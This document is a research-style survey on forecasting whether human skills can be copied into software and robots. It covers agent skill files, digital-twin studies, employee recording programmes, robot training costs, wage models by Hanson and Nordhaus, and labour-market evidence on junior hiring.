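A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, and may come with templates, worked examples or small programs. A memory file is similar, but the agent writes it from its own earlier work. Any number of agents can load the same file. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) argues that experts can put tacit judgement into such files precisely, though slowly, as when doctors turn their diagnostic experience into procedures. This works only for judgement that a doctor can, with some effort, put into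 words. Summarising work records automatically can lose even the explicit parts, which *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026) lists as the conditions for choosing one step over another, the fallback when a step fails, and the rule for when to stop.

### How closely software can copy a person

The best-known experiments on copying individuals test opinions and choices, not job performance. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The participants took the same surveys and experiments twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistent their answers were.

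On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched 69 percent of people's answers. People matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. But simulations that used only a person's age, gender, race and political views reached 71 percent on the same measure. A more informative score counts only the improvement over that baseline:

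transfer score = (copy − baseline) / (person − baseline)

The baseline's raw accuracy was about 58 percent, so the score is (69 − 58) / (81 − 58), or about 0.5. The interviews closed about half the gap between a guess based on demographics and the person's own consistency.

A revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds survey answers to the interviews. Among 200 people, the simulations matched the person 73 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for demographic simulations and 80 percent for the people themselves, which gives a transfer score of 0.63. The simulations did much worse in five economic games played for real money, where their choices were too rational. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by an average of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews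 reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is a serious limitation for copying a negotiator or a manager.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a digital twin of each person from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. In earlier tests, these twins had been 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Peng's team then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy and job preferences, and gave the twins the same questions.

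| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. Hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation improved more clearly but remained weak.

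The two studies used different models and records, so they don't directly contradict each other. The difference in questions probably also affected the results. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. The questions in the 19 new studies were often less closely related to anything in the twins' records. A reasonable interpretation is that a copy resembles its person on subjects close to those in the records and becomes more like a typical person on other subjects.

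Zanichelli and colleagues expect a model trained on a diary, as in the first section's example, to fail in new situations because the diary contains too little information about its author's mind. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 50 years would produce about 55 megabytes of text. The more detailed human brain model in the section on computing needs 2.7 petabytes of memory, about 50 million times as much. Much of that memory has nothing to do with any one skill, but many different minds could still have written the same diary. The model fills the gaps with what similar writers would say. This is often good enough for a standard contract, but if clients hire an expert because she disagrees with the standard advice, a copy that fills gaps this way loses what they value in her.

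Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, looked for this kind of value in files about four experts. The files came from a tool that collects a person's public writing and talks, extracts ideas and quotations, and writes a profile for an agent to load. Kassis separated three effects:

- **Knowledge:** with the files, the agent answered all 20 questions about obscure statements by the experts, compared with at most 10 from the model's memory. The questions came from the same material as the files, so a high score was almost guaranteed. A simple keyword search of that material answered 15 to 17.
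- **Voice:** AI judges could usually tell which expert an answer imitated when the prompt was short. They did worse when it included material about the task. A profile that the model wrote from memory was just as recognisable.
- **Judgement:** the agent found 94 to 97 percent of the problems planted in engineering tasks, with or without a profile. The tasks were too easy to show whether the files improved its decisions.

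Sounding like an expert is therefore weak evidence of having the expert's skill. Kassis proposes testing decisions where the expert disagrees with the model's default, since those are where a successful transfer would change the result.

### Measured gains from skill files

The evidence is better for files that describe how to do a task than for files that describe a person. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had written or selected. The files, which gave general expertise rather than answers, raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics. Li's team suggests that files help most where the model's training covered the procedures poorly.

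*SoK* (2026) reports that the first version of the benchmark found almost the same gain in pass rate, from 24.3 to 40.6 percent. The pass rate without the files has since risen by nearly ten points, but the benefit of the files hasn't shrunk. Both the tasks and the models changed between versions, so this is only weak evidence that better models still need human procedures.

Agents can't yet write these files reliably for themselves. When three systems wrote their own files before starting, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some spent too much effort writing them, and some followed incorrect instructions that were stated confidently.

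The average gain probably overstates what an employer would see. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, so their benchmark favours work that suits skill files. *SkillCT* (2026) cites another benchmark in which many public skill files helped little, and unsuitable ones lowered success rates and raised costs. Still, a good file can partly replace a stronger model. Running in the same agent software, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4 percent of tasks with files, while GPT-5.5 passed 51.5 percent without them. An expert's written procedure could therefore let an employer use copies of a cheaper model.

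### Recording people at work

In 2026, several companies tried to capture their own employees' skills. In April, Meta began recording mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on its US employees' work computers, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. In Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, Meta said its agents need real examples of how people use menus and buttons. It also said that managers could not see the data and that the company would not use it in performance reviews.

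Staff objected, especially because Meta was also planning to cut a tenth of its workforce. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition, and that the company later let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (Token Runner, 2026) reports a final count of over 1,800 signatures and conflicting accounts of whether the recordings trained any model. The programme shows what a large employer is willing to collect, but provides no measured gain.

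Recordings like these are well suited to teaching software to imitate routine computer use, though they reveal much less about judgement. A screen recording might show a manager rejecting an invoice but not the phone call that made her suspicious.

Managers at technology companies in China have been asking staff to document their work so that agents can reproduce it. The best-known tool for this is colleague.skill, described in the *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* paper. It uses a worker's messages and files from workplace apps to produce one set of instructions for how they work and another for how they communicate. According to Caixin Global (2026), Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, built it to preserve his team's institutional memory. But Zhou called it a provocation aimed at AI layoffs, according to The Insider's *Китайских работников IT-сферы массово заставляют тренировать собственных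 ИИ-заменителей*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

One engineer who tried the tool found the result "unexpectedly accurate", but this is only one user's impression. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong province where staff could question an AI model of a colleague who had resigned. Answering questions about old projects takes much less skill than taking over the job. The Insider reports that workplace agents still need constant supervision and often fail.

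Writing training data can take experts longer than doing the work itself. Caixin Global (2026) describes a Stanford student who took an internship writing animation scripts and found that her real task was teaching an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself. Such teaching is worthwhile only if the AI then does a lot of similar work.

Workers can also make the records worse. Koki Xu, an AI product manager in Beijing, published a tool that rewrites work instructions into generalities that are useless to an agent. Users can choose light, medium or heavy sabotage, depending on how closely their boss checks. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which knowledge workers could authorise either human or AI reuse of their expertise. They differed more in whether they shared it than in what they shared, and their worries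 about AI included losing control and being replaced. If the best experts refuse, a company could have thousands of well-written files and still lack the skills it most wants to copy. Forecasters should therefore record both how many people refuse to take part and how well the finished copies perform.

### Robots

Training a robot to do a task requires recordings of physical movement, which are much scarcer than text. A person usually makes these recordings by steering the robot remotely or guiding its arms through the task. Training on them produces a policy, a program that turns camera images and joint readings into movements.

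Fortune (2026) reports that humanoid robots in China can sort parcels in postal centres, though on a small scale, and are beginning to do other tasks such as directing traffic and making coffee. Food delivery robots are also spreading there. For forecasting, the number of demonstration hours needed for each task matters more than the range of tasks.

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to sort parcels. If the same policy then works at 50 sites, that is two hours of demonstrations per site. If every site has different shelves and lighting and needs its own 100 hours, the total is 5,000 hours, and the company is training each robot much as it would train a new employee. Tests should therefore use buildings and objects that are absent from the training recordings, because moving familiar parcels around a familiar table is too easy.

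Moving a skill between robot bodies is a separate problem, because the same joint commands move a longer arm to a different place. Developers can record the path of the hand instead of the joint angles, but a two-fingered gripper still can't copy every grip of a five-fingered hand. They can measure transfer by how much demonstration time it saves. If a new robot needs 20 hours of demonstrations with recordings from older models and 100 hours without them, the recordings have saved 80 percent of the time.

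A robot's purchase price is also a poor guide to what its work costs. The cost of an hour of human-speed work is

(purchase price / lifetime hours + upkeep + supervision) / speed relative to a person

An illustrative robot costs $30,000, works for 12,000 hours, and needs $1.50 an hour in upkeep and electricity. One supervisor, paid $40 an hour, looks after four robots. Each hour of robot work then costs $14, made up of $2.50 for the purchase price, $1.50 for upkeep and electricity, and $10 for supervision. If the robot works at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $28. Halving the purchase price would lower that to $25.50, but having each supervisor look after eight robots would lower it to $18. Forecasters should therefore track the number of robots per supervisor as well as the list price.

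Vendor demonstrations rarely settle whether a person's skills have been transferred. If a robot succeeds on 30 percent of attempts and the company films ten, the company has a 97 percent chance of filming at least one success. A video may also leave out a remote operator, weeks of rehearsal in the same room, or the person who resets the objects. Vendors of software copies can likewise choose questions close to the records used to build the copy. Kassis, unusually, reports that tests of his own tool failed to show that it transfers judgement, which makes his results easier to trust than a polished demonstration. A convincing robot test would count every attempt and every human intervention, at a site that the vendor didn't choose.

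### Expert hours per new job

Progress in both software and robots can be measured by the number of expert hours needed to bring a copy to a fixed standard on a job it hasn't done before. The count should include time spent demonstrating, writing, grading and correcting. Recording someone during ordinary work adds few hours to this count, so the hours of recorded work should be reported separately. Otherwise, a company that had recorded its staff for five years could appear to need almost no expert time.

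The copy should be tested on cases absent from the expert's records. The simplest way to get them is to stop recording on a certain date and use jobs that arrive later. Specialists would judge the results without knowing who did the work. The transfer score from earlier in this section can then be calculated, using the same model without the expert's records as the baseline. If the baseline model handles 60 percent of new cases acceptably, the copy 75 percent and the expert 90 percent, the score is 0.5, because the copy has gained half of what the expert could add. Testing a version built from the records of another expert in the same occupation would show whether the gain comes from this person's skill or from ordinary professional knowledge.

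Kassis also suggests comparing which cues the expert and the agent detect and when each stops. This could expose a copy that reaches the right answer by luck or by a habit that will fail in unusual cases.

It would be a strong early signal if transferring each new job took fewer hours of expert time than the last. Suppose a developer needs 400 hours for a claims assessor, 150 for a tax adviser and 40 for a building surveyor, and each copy meets the same standard. Then something learned from the earlier transfers is helping with the later ones. The order of jobs should be random, because a developer could produce the same trend by starting with the hardest. A single fast transfer would be much weaker evidence, since a general model may already have been able to do most of that job.

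A transferred skill also has to stay reliable over time. It can become outdated when laws or products change, even though software doesn't lose skills through lack of practice. A new version of the underlying model may follow old instructions differently, and a profile can preserve an opinion that its expert has since abandoned. Monthly tests of the same copy on new cases, along with a record of the expert hours needed to keep it up to standard, would show whether the transfer has replaced the expert's work or only reduced it.

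For physical work, the best signal would be one robot policy working unchanged at many sites. If an independent tester installed it in 20 unfamiliar warehouses and it met the standard in 19 without new demonstrations, an owner could expand by buying more robots and copying the policy onto them. How fast the owner could expand would then depend on how quickly factories could build robots and how many robots each supervisor could oversee.

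## Economic signs that copies are replacing paid labour

Tests of skill and cost show what copies could do, but not whether employers are using them instead of people. If they are, the effects should eventually appear in hiring, wages and the share of national income that goes to workers. Wages are hard to interpret, because the same technology can raise them for years and then lower them.

### Why wages can rise before they fall

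Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy with many kinds of job, each of which a person or a computer can do. The jobs complement one another, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. A surgeon's time, for instance, is worth more when the scans arrive sooner. As computers get cheaper, they take over more of the jobs, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage over computers.

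If b is the share of job types that computers do, Y is total output and H is the number of workers, the model gives

wage = ρ × (1 − b) × Y/H

where ρ is a constant, the share of income that pays for all these jobs, whoever does them. Cheaper computers raise output per worker, which raises the wage. They also crowd people into fewer kinds of job, which lowers it. The output figures below are invented to show how the balance can change.

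| Jobs done by computers | Output per worker | Wage (with ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 30 |

In this example, wages rise by two thirds while computers take over 40 percent of all job types. Wages are still above their starting level when people have only a tenth of the jobs left, but then they collapse.

How far wages fall depends on the jobs that are hardest for computers. If one person can do the work of ten computers in the last job that people hold, nobody will pay that person more than ten computers cost. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years. Wages could keep rising if the advantage has no limit, or if customers insist on being served by people. Even when wages fall, people who own a fixed share of the machines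 and other capital can get richer.

The change could also be quick. Hanson supposes that the human advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers would then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. At a more ordinary 2 percent, they would take about six years. In a simpler version of the model, with Hanson's cautious settings, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year while machines only complement people, and by 45 percent once they can replace them.

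The model leaves out some things that would slow or soften the change. It assumes that owners can build machines instantly, although the shortage of memory chips already limits how many copies can run, and it includes no new kinds of job for people to move into. But its main lesson doesn't depend on those assumptions. The model predicts that wages will rise in the early years of automation, so rising wages don't show that replacement is far away.

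### The order in which the signs should appear

Some parts of the economy can adjust faster than others. A client can replace a freelancer at the next job, while an employer may take years to reorganise a department. This difference in speed suggests the order of the signs below.

| Sign | Why it comes at this point | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices and less demand for contract tasks | Clients choose a supplier afresh for each task | Clients have less money to spend |
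| Less hiring | Leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone | Remote work makes beginners harder to train |
| Lower wages in particular occupations | Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff | The mix of workers has changed |
| A smaller share of income for labour | Copies must affect many occupations at once | Rising housing income and measurement errors |
| Faster economic growth | Copies must do much of the economy's work | A recovery, or a boom in building data centres |

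The order of these signs could vary. A recession might lead employers to dismiss workers early, and wages in a licensed profession might hold up long after software could do the work.

### AI companies as early users

AI companies get new models first and employ people who know how to use them, so they may show signs of replacement before other employers. Google and Anthropic report how much of their code AI writes, Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, and OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern. The companies produce these indicators themselves and define them differently. The share of code is based on the amount of text, the index depends on how someone rates each research task, and "intern" describes a level of ability. A forecaster can follow each indicator over time but can't use them to rank the companies.

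A large share of code doesn't mean that research goes much faster. If coding takes a share s of the staff's time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes 40 percent of the time on a job and becomes five times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the job would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and check them. This helps explain why studies of programmers find that AI raises the amount of code they produce far more than the number of releases.

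Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, but the company was also catching up with its competitors. OpenAI's agents complete more of the tasks that staff give them than in March, but their progress seems to have slowed after June. Neither result shows that a company needs fewer researchers to make the same progress. A count of staff hours per finished experiment, checked by an outsider, would be more useful to forecasters.

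### Contract work, adoption and revenue

Outside the AI companies, freelance markets should react early. When a client can get equally good work from software, a freelancer can't charge much more than the software costs per accepted task. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) lists freelance-market data among the signs of growing pressure on entry-level professional work.

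Freelance prices can fall for several reasons, so they are ambiguous on their own. If more people take up freelancing, prices fall but the number of jobs done by people rises. If software replaces freelancers, both fall. Both also fall when clients have less money to spend, but then they should fall for every kind of work, including tasks that AI still does badly. A useful data series would therefore track both the price and the number of jobs done by people, for a fixed set of tasks that AI can do and another set that it can't.

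Adoption surveys are weaker evidence of replacement, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or agents do half of its accounts. Adoption could therefore reach 100 percent without AI replacing anybody. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Surveys of workers give much higher figures. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, two recent surveys show the share of people who use generative AI at work rising towards 50 percent, while a third shows a fall. US firms are ahead of those in Britain, Germany and Australia in adoption, but expect to use AI only slightly more than they do now.

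Revenue at least shows that customers value the work. Li and Bye's revenue projection for the leading AI developers implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026. That would pay two million people $100,000 each. But if the software costs a tenth of what a person would, the same revenue buys the work of 20 million people. If customers mostly buy work that they would never have paid a person to do, the software replaces hardly anyone. A forecaster therefore needs to know what customers stopped paying for.

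### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

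Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent even in the most exposed of the five groups of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

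Two details fit the idea that software is doing work that firms used to give beginners. The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs are not leaving or losing them any faster than others. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use the AI system Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them with their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on written-down knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on tacit skill. This pattern is expected because tacit skill is difficult to transfer into software.

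Other explanations are still possible. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The ADP team tested this and other possibilities by comparing occupations with similar characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points slower employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the most exposed group than in the least exposed.

| Characteristic held constant | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
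|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap here, but education explains half or more of it, and what remains in the bottom row could be chance. This doesn't settle whether AI is responsible. If AI does the work that graduates used to do, then comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates hides part of its effect. There is also a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain by a weak market for graduates alone. However, some of the differences between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

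### The case for remote work

The most serious rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. Remote work and AI affect much the same occupations. When occupations are ranked by their exposure to each, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and janitors near the bottom. A study that measures only AI exposure can therefore mistake the effect of remote work for that of AI.

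Lambert and Schindler's data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Estimated separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires between occupations such as carpentry and financial analysis. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Firms that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

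AI can hardly have caused the early part of the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that the decline began about six months before the release of ChatGPT. Almost a year after that release, only 3.7 percent of US firms were using AI. OPB also describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

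It is puzzling that remote work explains so much in one study and so little in the other, especially since Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of it. This may be partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Lambert and Schindler looked at the split between junior and senior hires, which wouldn't change if AI reduced both equally, while the ADP study counted young people in work. The ADP study also runs to June 2026, so it includes months with much more capable AI agents.

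Remote work and AI may both be reducing the hiring of beginners. The newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine can read. If so, the earlier shift to remote work made replacement by AI easier. If remote work is the main cause, firms that bring their staff back to the office should start hiring beginners again. They shouldn't if the main cause is AI, and hiring should then also weaken in AI-exposed jobs that people have always done on site.

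For now, remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but AI is a plausible reason the decline has continued to deepen. The 19 percent figure may be an early sign of replacement, but it doesn't measure replacement. Broader statistics don't settle the cause either. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

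### Pay in exposed occupations

Wages should change after hiring does, and the evidence so far is inconsistent. The ADP study found no clear effect on base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. A study by Azar and colleagues, summarised by Lambert and Schindler, estimated that average wages in exposed firms fell by 4.5 percent and starting wages for junior positions by 6.3 percent. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT. The Danish study has the advantage of measuring who used AI, but two years may have been too short for changes in hiring to affect wages.

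Remote work is a rival explanation here too. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

Average pay can rise just because firms employ fewer juniors. A firm with 20 juniors on $60,000 and 80 seniors on $120,000 pays an average of $108,000. If it halves the number of juniors, the average rises to about $113,000, although nobody has had a raise. Forecasters can avoid mistaking this for wage growth by comparing the pay offered for the same post each year, or by following the same people over time.

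### Nordhaus's tests of the whole economy

If copies spread across most occupations, the effects should appear in the national accounts. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposed tests for an economic singularity, a point after which rapid progress in computing makes the whole economy grow much faster. In practice, Nordhaus takes this to mean growth above 20 percent a year.

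The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour and other inputs. At an elasticity of 1.25, a 1 percent fall in the price of information capital relative to labour makes firms use about 1.25 percent more of it relative to labour. They then spend a growing share of their budget on it, and economic growth speeds up as that share approaches 100 percent. Below an elasticity of one, the share shrinks, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference to growth.

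Nordhaus's 2017 draft gives the results below. The first test concerns what consumers buy and the other six concern how firms produce it.

| Test | What would suggest a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | Spending shifts towards goods with the fastest-falling prices | Negative |
| Substitution | The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Its growth speeds up | Negative |
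| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100 percent | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital relative to output | The ratio rises faster and faster | Negative |
| Information capital | It makes up a growing share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Unmeasured progress | Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | Negative |

Two of the seven tests were positive. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the published version, gives the same count, though its list of tests differs slightly and includes faster wage growth.

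The two dates are less well supported than the results. Capital's share of US income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and Nordhaus extended that trend in a straight line until the share reached 80 percent, around 2100. In Hanson's model, computers can take over half of all job types in four to six years after a long period of slow change, and a straight line fitted to the slow period would not predict that.

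The two economists also disagree about wages. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and a 10 percent annual improvement in capital. After 80 years, capital receives almost all income, yet wages are growing by 200 percent a year because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous total. In Hanson's model, a machine can fully replace a person in any given job, so wages fall with the price of machines. Labour's share of income falls in both models, so it is a more reliable sign of replacement than wages, although it appears later.

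### The 2026 update

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a version of these tests every month. It takes five of its twelve indicators from three of Nordhaus's tests. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because that could move either way, and two other tests because they are hard to measure regularly. The results on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
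|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

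Six of the twelve indicators reached at least a mild rating and none pointed the other way, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", which is a fair reading. The method compares recent data with what would be normal if each series had stayed near its 2010 level. An indicator gets a mild rating above the 80th percentile and a strong one above the 95th. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve would still reach at least a mild rating by chance. Several of the six that did so overlap, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence.

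A series that has kept rising since 2010 can also get a strong rating. Both strong indicators were rising long before generative AI, and neither shows a sudden change. Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement problems may account for much of the increase in capital's share. Some of the mild ratings could come from data centre construction, which uses equipment and electricity before the computers inside have replaced any workers.

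The supply-chain measures calculate how much of customers' spending on a product, such as electronics, goes to owners of capital rather than workers, including those at every supplier. A capital share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making more machines without paid labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. It should rise if copies start to build the hardware for further copies, and neither house prices nor a change in the mix of office workers would explain that rise.

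## Turning the signals into a forecast and a watch list

None of the series in the previous sections can show by itself whether copyable human-like capital is close. A forecaster has to combine signals that move at different speeds and sometimes come from the same data. The work can be done in six steps:

1. Define the event so that a stranger could judge whether it has happened by a stated date.
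2. List the components that the event needs.
3. Decide which component is likely to arrive last.
4. Choose indicators that measure progress on that component.
5. Write down in advance which values would change the forecast, and by how much.
6. Check the indicators on a fixed schedule and update the forecast.

### An event that someone can judge

A forecast can shift by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

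A good starting point is the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Few employers would pay five times the wage, but if running costs keep falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the system would cost no more than the human labour within about a year.

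LEAP asks whether more than half of its panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert puts the chance of this before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it happens, gives 2050 as the median year. Together these imply a roughly 40 percent chance by 2050.

A forecast of how a panel will vote is easy to misread as the probability of an outcome. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a figure of 23 percent for rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, which is different from giving the scenario a 23 percent probability. If everyone were confident that 23 percent would choose it, the chance that a majority would choose it would be close to zero.

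Other definitions describe something nobody can observe. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, forecasts when AI will be an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition captures the software's value well, but no company is likely to test it.

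The three events below could each be judged. Their dates and numbers are illustrative.

- **Whole brain emulation:** by the end of 2050, a model built from a scan of one person's brain, covering at least 90 percent of its neurons, recalls facts that the person sealed in a written record before the scan. It learns a skilled job and does it for six months for no more than the usual wage. A second copy costs less than 1 percent of what the first cost to create.
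- **Trained AI:** by the end of 2030, one AI system on general sale completes 100 recent projects in each of ten non-physical occupations drawn at random. Clients who don't know who did the work accept it at least as often as they accept professionals' work. The total cost, including checking, is no higher.
- **Skill transfer:** by the end of 2030, a copy of a named expert's skill closes at least 80 percent of the gap between a general model and the expert. The test uses 200 cases that arrived after recording stopped, and the expert has spent no more than 100 hours on the transfer. For physical work, one robot policy must also meet the standard at 19 of 20 unfamiliar sites.

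The forecaster should name the judges in advance and decide how to resolve the question if nobody runs the test. Otherwise, people who disagree about the forecast will probably also disagree about whether the event has happened.

### Choosing thresholds that would change a forecast

For emulation, scanning and neuroscience are far short of what emulating a human brain requires. Neuroscience needs closer monitoring because a breakthrough there could come with the least warning. For trained AI, the limiting component is probably reliability on long jobs with unclear goals, since many systems are already cheap to run. For skill transfer, it is probably performance on cases missing from the expert's records. These judgements need regular review because a breakthrough in one component can leave another as the limiting one.

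The order of arrival also affects how dangerous emulation would be. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that earlier emulation would probably be safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. A forecast of when emulation will arrive should therefore include an estimate of how many copies could run at that time.

A threshold is useful only if crossing it would change someone's mind. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, then estimated it again assuming AI had passed certain tests.

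| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate would more than double, but the experts' would barely change. Neither group thought AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning problems, would be very informative, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. A good threshold is one that the forecaster expects AI to cross only if progress is fast.

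For example, the time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks, at 80 percent success, was about 16 minutes in October 2026. By October 2027, it would pass two hours if it doubled every four months, but reach about 23 minutes if it kept growing as slowly as it did between March and October 2026. A value above one hour at that point would therefore be evidence of fast progress, and one below 30 minutes would be evidence of slow progress.

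Sarma and colleagues warn against tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, without dramatic changes in policy. It is more realistic to commit to a review when a threshold is crossed. They suggest triggers such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research.

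### The updating arithmetic

Let the fast path mean that the event happens by the stated date, and the slow path that it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × P(signal | fast path) / P(signal | slow path)

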